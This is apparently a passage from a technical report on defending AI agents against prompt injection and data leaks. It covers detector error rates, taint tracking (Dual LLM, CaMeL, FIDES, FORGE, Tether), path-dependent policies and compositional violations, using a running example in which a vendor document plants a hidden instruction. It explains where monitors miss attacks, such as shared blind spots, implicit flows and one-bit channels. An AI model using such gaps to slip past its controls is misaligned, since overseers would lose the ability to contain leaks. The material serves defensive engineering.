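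Suppose a company runs five checks on every tool call, and each wrongly blocks 2% of good calls. If their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 9.6%, of good calls. A task that needs ten calls has to pass 50 checks, and the probability that it finishes without a false alarm is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. Nearly two-thirds of such tasks therefore run into at least one false alarm, even though each check has a low error rate.

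The benefit of stacking detectors also depends on how independent their misses are. If three detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.1%, of attacks. If they share the same blind spots, an attack that gets past one gets past all of them, and the combined miss rate is still 10%. Three detectors built on the same language model, or trained on the same examples, may have a combined miss rate closer to 10%.

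Overlap between checks reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. If the five checks always raised false alarms on the same calls, they would block only 2% of good calls, and 82% of ten-call tasks would finish without interruption. But checks that agree so closely probably also miss the same attacks, in which case all five would protect the company no better than one.

Yang and colleagues tested two safeguards, separately and together, on 453 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests whether an agent's actions reveal private information. Without either safeguard, the agent leaked something in 35.0% of cases. PrivacyChecker reduced this to 18.4% and GuardianAgentFlow to 16.6%, so each let through about half of the leaks. If their failures were independent, the two together should let through about a quarter, or 8.7% of all cases. The measured rate was 14.8%, only slightly below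 the rate for GuardianAgentFlow alone. The comparison is inexact because the two safeguards act at different stages, but it suggests that many leaks escaped both for the same reasons. The agent's replies were about as helpful with both safeguards as with either one.

Correlated errors also appear in Pathak and Jain's work on GAAT. Assuming independent noise, they calculated from 2% data noise and a 1.1% false positive rate that GAAT should wrongly quarantine agents at most 3.08% of the time. The rate was higher in 15.62% of 10,000 simulations, which they attribute to correlated noise.

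Correlation cannot have raised the average much, because the chance of at least one of two errors is at most the sum of their rates, which is 3.1% here. More likely, correlated errors came in clusters, so some simulations had far more errors than the average. Similarly, an operator could see the checks block very little for a month and then block almost everything for an afternoon.

A company can reduce false alarms by requiring agreement between detectors before it blocks a call. This table assumes three independent detectors that each miss 10% of attacks and wrongly flag 2% of good calls:

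| Alarms needed to block a call | Attacks missed | Good calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Three | 27.1% | Less than 0.001% |

Requiring two alarms to block an action cuts false blocks to about a fiftieth but lets through 28 times as many attacks. It also means one denial is no longer final, so it is a poor choice for exact rules such as the ban on sending prices, where a single denial should be enough.

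Exact rules don't accumulate random errors in this way. The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested requires four separate policies to hold, with 24 rules in total. It wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless runs on one set of coding tasks and 5.0% on another, and each run can include many actions.

Statistical checks can also trigger responses milder than blocking. When Pathak and Jain replaced GAAT's graded responses with a choice between allow and deny, its false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. They traced the rise to borderline cases, with confidence between 0.48 and 0.52, that the simpler system had to deny. A detector that is right only about half the time in such cases can still usefully flag a call for review.

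## Tracking influence from one step to the next

Suppose the agent had emailed the vendor straight after step 2 to confirm that the document had arrived. Its prompt would have held only the operator's instructions and Ana's request, so it could not have leaked an internal price or followed a hidden instruction. At step 7 the agent calls the same tool, perhaps with the same address. By then the prompt also contains the vendor's document and the price file, and either could have influenced the email.

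Even a close reading wouldn't always tell the two emails apart. "We accept your offer" is an ordinary sentence in a business email, but it is dangerous if the agent wrote it because of the vendor's document. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, concludes from recent defences that harm can come from what influenced an action as well as from what the action contains. The software therefore needs the action's provenance, a record of the earlier messages and tool responses that may have influenced it. Anything that untrusted content may have influenced carries a mark called taint.

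### One label for the whole context

The simplest way to track influence is to keep one label for the agent's context, meaning everything in its current prompt. In a basic design that Costa and colleagues describe, the context starts with the label of the operator's and user's messages. Each time a message or tool response arrives, the software joins its label to the existing one:

ℓ<sub>context</sub> ← ℓ<sub>context</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>new</sub>

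Everything the model then produces, including each tool call, gets the label of the whole context. This is deliberately cautious, because nobody can propagate labels through a language model precisely. In Ana's run the label changes twice:

| After step | What has just arrived | Integrity of the context | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ana's request | Trusted | Everyone |
| 4 | The vendor's document | Untrusted | Everyone |
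| 6 | The price file | Untrusted | Ana, Ben |

A join never makes a label less restrictive, so the context cannot become trusted again later in the run.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two standard checks, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

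- Trusted action: the agent may make a consequential call, such as a payment, only if it decided on the call in a trusted context. The policy can also require particular arguments to be trusted.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data *d* to a set of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ readers(*d*), so every recipient must be among the permitted readers.

Permitted flow can't prevent a hidden instruction from causing a call, but it limits where the data can go. Trusted action prevents the call, but it places no limit on what an agent in a trusted context may send. Four emails that Ana's agent might write show how the checks differ:

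| Email | Trusted action | Permitted flow |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the vendor's document, to Ana | Fails | Passes |
| "We accept your offer", to the vendor, after reading only its document | Fails | Passes |
| Internal prices, to an outside address, at step 7 | Fails | Fails |
| Internal prices, to an outside address, in a run with no untrusted content | Passes | Fails |

Kolluri and colleagues require trusted action for consequential calls, but tools that send data out need to pass only one of the two checks. If no outsider has influenced the context, they treat the release of restricted data as the user's own decision. This rule would stop the third email and allow the other three. That is too loose for Ana's company, because the second email could commit it to a purchase and the fourth breaks its ban on sending prices out. Requiring both checks for every email would be too strict,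 because it would stop Ana's summary.

The company could get the result it wants by choosing checks based on the recipient. Emails to staff would need to pass only the permitted flow check, while emails to outside addresses would need to pass both checks. The summary would then reach Ana, and the software would block the other three.

However, once the agent had read the vendor's document, it could not send the vendor even a thank-you note. This is over-tainting, where the software restricts actions that the untrusted content did not influence. If Ana then asked the agent to pay a different supplier from the company's own ledger, the trusted-action check would block that payment too.

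Costa and colleagues found many such cases when they applied context labels to simulated banking tasks. Several tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, which blocks most of the banking tools, including those for scheduling a payment and updating the user's details. In a simulated Slack workspace, an agent lowered the context's integrity by looking up the list of channels, although the user had already named the one to use. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email with a list of ten things to do, each of which needs a consequential call. After the agent reads the email, all ten calls fail the check.

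*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* calls the gradual build-up of restrictions "label creep" and warns that it can make an agent unusable. An operator can clear the label by starting a new context for each task. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider this secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. Starting fresh suits Ana's unrelated payment better than a follow-up question about the vendor's offer.

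### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The context would stay trusted if the model that chooses the actions never received untrusted text. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models to do this. A privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but reads only trusted input. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

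With this pattern, the agent would handle Ana's request as follows:

1. The controller passes Ana's request to the planner, which is the privileged model.
2. The planner requests the vendor's document. The controller runs the file-reading tool, stores the text in a variable called $VAR1 and gives the planner only that name.
3. The planner requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller inserts the document into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
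4. The planner requests an email to Ana with $VAR2 as its body. The controller fills in the summary and sends it.

The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot open the price file or send an email. The controller also has to keep that model's summary away from the planner, because the summary might repeat the instruction. Willison allows an exception for output that software can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

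Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner removes the protection. Output from the quarantined model can also mislead the user directly. For example, the summary could include instructions for Ana to paste a block of scrambled text into a website, when the text is an encoded copy of private data.

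Google DeepMind researchers identified another flaw in the pattern when they designed a successor called CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to find the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model reads the address from the notes, where an attacker may have planted an instruction to return a different one. If so, the assistant sends the document to the wrong address even though its plan was correct.

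The two models protect the control flow (the choice and order of the steps) but not the data flow (the values passed between steps).

### Checking each value in CaMeL

CaMeL protects both. The planner first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python, before any tool has returned data. Suppose that Ana asks the agent to thank the contact named in the vendor's document. An illustrative program, modelled on Willison's, would be:

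```
document = read_file("vendor_offer.pdf")
address = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the contact's email address in [document]",
    output_schema=EmailStr
)
send_email(
    recipient=address,
    subject="Your offer",
    body="Thank you. We have received your document."
)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables come from which others. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, that can record its source and who may read it. When the program reaches the step that sends the email, the interpreter finds that `address` comes from `document`, which is untrusted. A rule that requires a trusted recipient therefore stops the call, and the software can ask Ana whether the address is right. If she had typed the address herself, the software would send the email without asking.

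The quarantined model in this program must return text formatted as an email address. It therefore can't pass on a paragraph of instructions, but it could return an attacker's address, so the check on where the address came from is still necessary.

CaMeL gives up flexibility in return. According to Kolluri and colleagues, its plan can't depend on what the tools return during the run. If Ana asks the agent to follow a checklist for registering a vendor, the planner would have to write the program without knowing its steps. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often have good reason to take new instructions from what they read. An agent summarising one software issue may discover that the issue depends on another, and rightly decide to read both. In their view, a useful adjustment differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

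### Letting the planner choose what to read in FIDES

FIDES, the full system that Costa and colleagues built, lets the planner react to tool responses while it works. It hides a part of a response only if that part would make the context's label more restrictive. When the agent reads Ana's inbox, for instance, the planner could receive the arrival times as ordinary text and a variable name in place of each email's body.

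The call and its arguments have separate labels. A policy for sending messages can require that the decision to send and the recipient both be trusted, while the body may contain untrusted text. In Ana's original task, the planner decides to email her because she asked for it, and only the body comes from the vendor's document. The software can therefore allow this email even under a strict trusted-action check, which would have blocked it if the planner had read the document.

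The planner can also inspect a variable. Its text then enters the context and raises the label, as in the basic design. Inspection makes tasks such as the checklist possible, but it restricts the calls that follow. With the policy checks switched off, some attacks on FIDES succeeded because the planner could inspect untrusted variables and then act on their contents.

For many tasks the planner needs only a small fact from the hidden text. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to read three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add it to the calendar:

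1. The agent reads the emails and stores the untrusted parts in variables.
2. The planner has the quarantined model determine whether any email requests a meeting. The software restricts the output to true or false.
3. The planner inspects that one answer.
4. If the answer is true, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, without reading the details.

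The label on the answer includes its type. Types are ranked by how much information they can carry, from true or false, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can let an untrusted true-or-false answer influence a consequential call but refuse untrusted free text, which can contain an instruction.

An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, or one bit for true or false. This limit applies to each answer separately, so 20 true-or-false answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2<sup>20</sup>). An operator should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the type of answer. Even one bit can do harm if an action depends on it alone. If the planner pays an invoice whenever the quarantined model reports that the invoice matches an order, whoever wrote the invoice needs to control only that answer. Costa and colleagues left restricted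 outputs out of their main experiments because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them, so those results don't show how well the method resists such an attack.

How much a company loses by hiding text depends on its tasks. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return. It does in 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks, but in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. For the others, a fixed plan is enough, though the quarantined model often has to process some text.

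A planner that works without the text also makes mistakes. It sometimes confused variable names, and in one banking task it acted on too little information. The user wanted the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could read the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were stored in variables. It decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the transaction's description. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the password change broke no rule.

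Kolluri and colleagues try to reduce needless inspection by giving the planner the labels and each tool's policy. Their agent, Prudentia, has to justify inspecting a variable and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. Inspecting one untrusted variable taints the context, after which hiding the others no longer keeps any action available, so Prudentia reveals them all.

Separation can't ensure that the quarantined model's output is correct. Costa and colleagues note that an email could contain an instruction to produce an empty summary. Ana could likewise receive an empty or flattering summary of the vendor's offer, even if the planner followed her request exactly. A stricter policy could stop the agent from sending any untrusted text, but then she would receive no summary.

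### Tracking the origin of one value with types

Sometimes a company needs to know only that one value came from an approved source. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) enforces this with types, the categories a programming language uses to decide which values a function accepts. The agent writes its actions as a Haskell program, and a type checker rejects any unsafe program before it runs.

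In their example, an agent compiles a bibliography, and every entry has to come from DBLP, a database of computer-science papers. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP returns a value of a type called Trusted. The agent's code can't create a Trusted value any other way, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only this type. The agent can sort and filter the entries with its own code, but it can't add one it invented.

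Ana's company could use the same method against the false bank account number in the vendor's document. If the payment function accepted only account numbers fetched from the company's vendor register, a number copied from the document would fail the type check. The agent could still fetch a genuine number for the wrong vendor, because the type records only where the number came from.

Unlike CaMeL, Zhou and colleagues' method doesn't require the whole plan in advance. The agent's program can call the model again with a tool's result in the prompt, and the new program has to obey the same restrictions or stricter ones. But someone has to write the types and functions for each policy, so the method is most useful to a company that builds its own agents.

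### A graph of events

FORGE, the program that checks an agent's actions against written rules, tracks influence from outside the agent, so operators don't have to redesign it. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, February 2026) introduced FORGE under the name PCAS. The planner can read the vendor's document as usual while FORGE records the events of the run as a graph.

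Each message, tool call and tool response is an event. An edge from one event to a later one means the later event may depend on the earlier one. When a model produces a message, FORGE adds an edge to it from every message in the history the model received. When a tool returns a response, FORGE adds an edge to it from the call that requested it. One event "happens before" another if a path of edges leads from the first to the second.

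This relation comes from research on distributed systems, where many computers work at once, and it differs from the order of entries in a log. Suppose that one agent reads the vendor's document while another, working separately, emails a customer. A log has to list one of these events first, but the graph has no path between them, so it correctly shows that the document did not influence the email.

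The rules are in a form of Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known ones. In the rules below, based on those of Palumbo and colleagues, the symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
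```

The second and fourth rules are recursive, which means that each uses its own conclusion as a condition. If *x* depends on *y*, and *y* depends on a tainted event, the second rule marks *y* and then *x*, and it can continue along a chain of any length. Cedar, the language in which Ana's company wrote its first email rule, can't follow paths through a graph in this way. Datalog also guarantees that the evaluation finishes, which matters because the agent has to wait for the verdict.

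Palumbo and colleagues number the events of the running example from *v*<sub>0</sub>, so each number is one lower than the step in Ana's run. The rules mark the events like this:

| Event | What happens | Depends directly on | Tainted? | Has a secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>0</sub> | The operator configures the agent | Nothing | No | No |
| *v*<sub>1</sub> | Ana makes her request | Nothing | No | No |
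| *v*<sub>2</sub> | The agent requests the vendor's document | *v*<sub>0</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub> | No | No |
| *v*<sub>3</sub> | The tool returns the document | *v*<sub>2</sub> | Yes, as untrusted input | No |
| *v*<sub>4</sub> | The agent requests the price file | *v*<sub>0</sub> to *v*<sub>3</sub> | Yes, through *v*<sub>3</sub> | No |
| *v*<sub>5</sub> | The tool returns the prices | *v*<sub>4</sub> | Yes, through *v*<sub>4</sub> | Yes, as sensitive input |
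| *v*<sub>6</sub> | The agent attempts an outside email | *v*<sub>0</sub> to *v*<sub>5</sub> | Yes | Yes |

FORGE holds the email at *v*<sub>6</sub> until the graph includes everything the email depends on. The rules then derive Tainted(*v*<sub>6</sub>) and HasSecret(*v*<sub>6</sub>), and the call shows that the recipient is outside the company. All three conditions of the last rule hold, so FORGE denies the call and returns the reason to the agent. The agent can still email Ana her summary, because she is not an outside recipient.

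The price file becomes tainted at *v*<sub>5</sub> even though the company wrote it, because the vendor's document may have led the agent to open the file. The taint correctly records this possible influence, but it is no reason to doubt the prices. A company that also wants to judge accuracy should record each file's origin in a separate label.

The last rule requires both taint and a secret. It would therefore allow an outside email with prices in a run that contained no untrusted content, for example if the agent simply misunderstood Ana. The company can close this gap with a shorter rule that denies any outside email with a secret behind it:

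```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a).
```

It doesn't have to change the graph or the other rules to add this one.

For a single agent in one conversation, these rules are no more precise than a label on the whole context, because the model receives the entire history each time and every event after *v*<sub>3</sub> is therefore tainted. The graph becomes more precise when agents work in parallel, or when the rules examine particular arguments. A second policy by Palumbo and colleagues examines arguments in this way. It checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether the action's destination or target came from an acceptable source. Under this policy, Ana's agent could pay the other supplier after reading the vendor's document, provided she had asked for the payment and the account number came from the company's records.

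This policy lets agents complete more ordinary tasks than the FIDES checks do when FORGE enforces both, but it protects only the parts of an action that its rules examine. For example, if no rule covers the reference text on a payment, the vendor's document may still influence that text.

FORGE's guarantee also depends on complete records. A missing edge can hide the influence that should have blocked a harmful action. Harmless actions may also be blocked if the records contain unnecessary edges. If the agent's code opens its own network connection through a channel that FORGE doesn't monitor, FORGE can't check that action against its rules.

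### Labels that stay with files

Data can also move without passing through the model's prompt. Ana's agent could run a command that copies the price file over a file called `summary.txt`, and then attach that file to an email. The prompt's label would stay public because the model never read the prices.

Tether handles this case by keeping a label on every file. Sistla and colleagues show why with an agent that may upload a status report to an outside site but may not upload the company's server inventory. The agent runs three commands:

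| Command | Label on the report beforehand | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow |
| Copy the server inventory over the report | Public | Allow, and change the report's label to sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Deny |

The first and third commands have identical text, so a rule based only on that text would have to allow both or deny both.

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it on a temporary layer over the file system and records its system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system. It holds any outgoing network requests in the meantime. It then translates the record into simpler actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the changes permanent; otherwise, it discards them.

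The labels change according to fixed rules. When the agent reads a file, the file's label joins the context's label. When the agent writes something from its context to a file, the context's label joins the file's. A direct copy gives the new file the label of the old one, joined with a label for the folder it goes into, and leaves the context's label unchanged. An agent can therefore copy the inventory and still upload unrelated public files. If it tries to hide the inventory by copying it through several temporary files, each copy keeps the sensitive label. If it replaces the report with a public file, the report can become public again, which is impossible with a label on the whole context.

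Tether still can't track what happens inside a program. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them, even if the script wrote only the date. It also can't follow individual pieces of data through a database or background service that it doesn't trace, though it can block all access to the database or service. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation step by generating chains of file operations, carrying them out through randomly chosen system mechanisms and comparing the resulting labels with the correct ones. These tests can expose missed data flows, but their proofs about the policy language don't cover the translation.

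### What the model's output depends on

None of these systems can determine which parts of a prompt affected a model's output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of influence that a tracker would have to find. Influence is explicit if pieces of the source appear in the output, perhaps in altered form, as when a summary mentions a price. It is implicit if the source controls the decision to produce the output but none of the source's content appears in the output. At step 5, the vendor's document may lead the agent to open the price file through a tool call that contains none of the document's words, and a search for copied text would miss that influence.

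Context labels and FORGE's graph assume that the output depends on everything the model received, which can overstate influence. CaMeL and FIDES avoid much of this problem for the planner by keeping untrusted text out of its prompt, but the problem remains for the quarantined model. In FIDES, that model's output takes the joined label of the context and every variable in the query. So a one-line answer drawn from a single trusted report is labeled untrusted if the query also included the vendor's document.

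Separation also fails if a pasted letter or a malicious tool description reaches the planner labeled as trusted, because no later check would detect the mistake.

Costa and colleagues prove a formal guarantee for confidential data, but even with correct labels it covers only explicit flows. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from the agent's choices. For example, if the agent visited a competitor's website only when an internal price was above a certain level, the visit would reveal that the price was above that level. Preventing this leak would require forbidding any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues judged too restrictive for practical use.

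Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the over-approximation. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages mattered to a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original, and it can carry a less restrictive label because the model did not receive the other messages. The method requires extra computation and depends on identifying the relevant messages first.

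*Ghost in the Agent* instead gives each taint label a confidence score between 0 and 1. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes other systems that have a language model read the record of a run and judge where the information went. Both methods could free an agent from many needless restrictions, but they reintroduce statistical judgement into an otherwise exact check. A company would have to choose how much apparent influence to tolerate, and an attacker could look for wording whose influence the tracker underestimates. Missing real influence is also more harmful than reporting influence that isn't there. If the tracker wrongly reports that the price file influenced an email, Ana has to send a harmless message herself, but if it misses the file's influence, the prices leave the company and nobody can get them back.

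## Checking limits and sequences over the whole workflow

Labels and provenance can stop a leak, but they don't track total spending or record whether a manager has approved a purchase. The purchasing agent that Kurady and colleagues describe could work entirely from trusted data and still break its $250 daily limit with three purchases of $90. To catch this, the enforcement point needs facts about the whole run, such as how much the agent has spent, which steps it has completed and who carried them out.

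### Policies that depend on the path

Kaptein and colleagues give such rules a general form. Each policy is a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path so far and *s* is the step it proposes next. Σ is the organisation's shared state, which holds facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have opened which kinds of data. The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy, though most practical rules return only 0 or 1.

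For the daily limit, the function adds the price in *s* to the purchases in *P* and returns 1 if the total exceeds $250. It returns 0 for the first two purchases and 1 for the third, which would bring the total to $270.

Static access control is the special case of the function that ignores the path. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if that agent may take that type of action and 1 otherwise. Both inputs are the same for the first purchase and the third, so the result is the same too. A $100 limit on each purchase also uses the price but still ignores the path. An instruction in the prompt isn't a case of the function, because it only makes some steps less likely.

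Rules differ in how much they need to know. These examples are adapted from Kaptein and colleagues:

| Rule | Facts it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent may run only during permitted hours | Identity and the current time |
| A check for personal data must come before any access to it | Path and proposed step |
| A high-risk agent needs human approval before any external action | Identity, path and proposed step |
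| An agent that has used data from a bank's advisers may not act for its traders | Identity, path, proposed step and shared state |

The software can keep a few values, such as the total spent and whether an approval has occurred, and update them after every step instead of rereading the whole path. These values must hold enough detail for the rules. The approval rule as written by Kaptein and colleagues accepts any earlier approval, so a manager's approval of a harmless email at step 3 would also allow a different email at step 30. The software should record which action the manager approved.

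To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the chance that the step violates at least one of them:

1 − (1 − π<sub>1</sub>)(1 − π<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − π<sub>*n*</sub>)

For rules that return only 0 or 1, this formula is the same as deny-overrides. With graded scores it can mislead, because many low scores can combine into a high one. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64. The formula also treats the scores as independent probabilities, and nobody has yet tested the scores against real violation rates.

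The framework is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. Some of its authors work for Kyvvu, which develops a policy engine of this kind.

### Four violations that step checks miss

Kurady and colleagues use the term "compositional policy violation" for a run in which every step passes its own check but the whole breaks a policy. They describe four kinds, each with its own repair:

| Violation | What happens | What to store | Where to check |
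|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Steps within their own limits exceed a limit on the total | A running total for whatever the limit covers | Before each step that adds to the total |
| Threshold laundering | A figure passes its check, then a later step raises it past the limit | Every entry behind the figure | Again, just before the decision takes effect |
| Authority creep | Several steps remove items that would have sent the case to someone more senior | The original items and the reason for each removal | Where the software decides who handles the case |
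| Context collapse | Summaries drop facts until the file supports a different decision | The original documents | Before the reviewer's decision takes effect |

This paper is also conceptual, and its cases are constructed examples. Three of its four authors list addresses at RunCtrl, a company in the field.

### Running totals

Fixing the problem with the three purchases requires adding a missing check. That check must total spending across everything the limit covers. If the limit applies to a department that buys under two account names, the software could record $180 under one name and $90 under the other, and neither total would exceed the limit. Keeping a longer log wouldn't help until someone linked the accounts.

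The total can also be a risk score rather than a sum of money. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, a loan applicant's income, requested amount and debt ratio each pass their own test. Their combined credit-risk score is high enough to require a referral, but no step calculates it.

An operator can tell the model how much of the budget remains, but *Agent Contracts* (2026) treats such prompts as best-effort and adds an outside monitor that measures consumption after each action and halts the run at the limit. This suits computing costs, where a small overshoot does little harm. Purchases have to be checked before they are made, because this monitor would record a purchase over the limit only after the money was spent.

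*APEX* (2026) describes a payment system that checks each payment against a policy before settling it. In its experiments, the policy cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the system blocked those over budget. A spending limit is supposed to block such requests, but because it blocks whichever ones come last, it may block the purchase the company needed most.

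### Re-checking at commitment

A check can be correct when the software makes it and out of date when the action takes effect. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) give the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two transfers of 1 credit each arrive together from different accounts. Each check finds a total of 9 and allows its transfer, so the total reaches 11.

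Peng and Wu call this stale authorization. Ordinary database protections may not catch it, because the transfers change different accounts and conflict only through the shared limit. Including the current total in each request doesn't help, since both requests would show the same total, 9. The risk grows when several agents share one budget.

*APEX* calculates daily spending only from payments that have been settled or used, so two payments in progress might both pass even if together they exceed the limit. *AESP* (2026), another payment protocol, prevents this by checking the daily, weekly and monthly totals and reserving the amount before processing any other request. But it approves a payment if any one policy permits it, so a company-wide limit has to appear in every policy. Otherwise, a payment could pass under a policy that omits the limit.

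Human review lengthens the delay between checking a limit and making the transfer. A manager may receive a request when the team has spent 9 of its 10 credits, and another transfer may use the last credit while she decides. The software can keep her approval valid by reserving the credit, but then other work can't use it in the meantime. If the software instead checks the total again when she answers, the credit stays available, but she may have reviewed the request for nothing.

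Peng and Wu consider parallel actions correct if they have the same result as running the actions one at a time in some order, with each action passing the policy immediately before it takes effect. One lock on the whole system would achieve this, but unrelated actions would have to wait for each other. A programmer could also write the check into the database transaction for each tool, but the policy would then be hard to find and change. Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, keeps the policy in its own file and protects only the data the policy depends on. In a scripted purchasing workflow with no language model, MasuGate prevented violations that occurred with two existing governance tools.

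### Figures and files that change along the way

Stale figures can also cause errors when steps run one at a time. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that refers an account to a manager if its losses over five years exceed $250,000. The first document shows losses of $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, which brings the total to $285,000. The step that reads this document has no referral rule and no other step repeats the check, so the insurer issues a quote automatically.

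A single check immediately before the quote can cover losses, premium and exposure if the software has stored all three figures and can apply each rule. Kurady and colleagues accept a final check for one figure but argue that it doesn't generalise, because the three figures become final at different steps. This overstates the difficulty, since they propose roughly the same check and object only to calling it a check on one step. The early check is still useful because it can send an account to a manager before other steps waste work on it.

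Authority creep is harder to repair. The same insurer escalates any account with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. The agent finds four: an expired certificate, mismatched addresses, an unclassified loss and a floor area discrepancy. One component decides that the addresses belong to the same property, another matches the loss to a claim already on file, and a third judges the floor area discrepancy to be within a 5% tolerance. Only the expired certificate still counts as an exception, so nobody escalates the account.

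Kurady and colleagues distinguish correcting an error, which has one right answer, from choosing between reasonable interpretations, but their example blurs the two. If the first two removals were correct, there were only ever two real exceptions, and the account never needed to be escalated. The example works only if those removals were also judgement calls that someone senior might have made differently.

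To fix this, the component that decides on escalation would use the policy's own definition to recount the four original exceptions in the raw record, since recounting the processed list would again give a count of one. Earlier components have to mark exceptions as resolved rather than delete them, because no later check can recover a deleted exception.

A recount also needs someone or something to judge which exceptions are material. If the same language model judges both times, it may make the same mistake twice. Kurady and colleagues recommend an independent judge that works from the text of the policy rather than from past decisions. Even an objective recount can be wrong if the software misreads a document or counts one loss twice under different claim numbers.

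In context collapse, the file itself loses information as it is summarized. Suppose an insurance application contains five facts that together support a referral: an unclear business classification, an unverified sprinkler certificate, a gap in coverage, pending litigation and a $180,000 loss still under investigation. One summary leaves out the certificate. The next leaves out the gap and the litigation because neither affects the price, and it lists the loss as "$180,000" without mentioning the investigation. When an underwriter reviews the file, the unclear classification is the only remaining reason for a referral, and she approves the application.

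Each summary is faithful to the one before it, so a check at each step would pass. On the paper's illustrative scale, the three summaries drift by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07, all within tolerance, but the last is 0.19 away from the original. A more careful underwriter would reach the same decision, because she can't see the missing facts. Longer summaries may not help much. Kurady and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which raising the length limit barely reduced the number of changed decisions.

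They propose keeping the original documents and using them to work out the decision again before it takes effect. They admit that this can take nearly as much work as deciding without automation. Copying the important facts, with their qualifiers, unchanged beside every summary would take less work but protect only the facts that someone marked as important.

### Required order and separate duties

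Some policies concern order rather than amounts. Agent-C, described by Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks each proposed tool call against a record of earlier calls, their results and the state of the tools. One of its rules covers a shop's agent that looks up orders. Before the agent may open an order:

- it must have looked up the customer by email, and the lookup must have succeeded
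- the customer it found must own the order
- the order must exist

Without the ownership condition, the rule would require only an earlier lookup, and a customer could prove her own identity and then read someone else's order.

If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C makes the model generate another. On simulated customer-service tasks, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. A complete check on every call should produce 100% compliance, so the change in the share of tasks completed is more informative. That share rose from 71.8% to 75.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% with GPT-5. Part of the rise is explained by the scoring, which counted a task as completed only if the agent also complied with the policy.

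Separation of duties also depends on who took each step. Ana's company might require that nobody both registers a vendor and approves its first payment. Access control can enforce this by never giving one person both permissions, but a small team may need everyone to be able to do either job. A rule on the path can let the same person do both jobs, but not for the same vendor. To apply it, the software has to record who took each step and on whose behalf. Otherwise, Ana could have her agent register the vendor and then approve the payment herself. Even when two people are involved, their judgements may not be independent, because the same forged document could mislead both Ana's agent and Ben's.

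### Evidence on unsafe sequences

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) tested whether rules about combinations of tool calls catch what checks on single calls miss. They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with one tool call and eight with several. In one of the multi-call scenarios, an agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits each action, but the rules block the workflow because a sensitive read comes before an external update.

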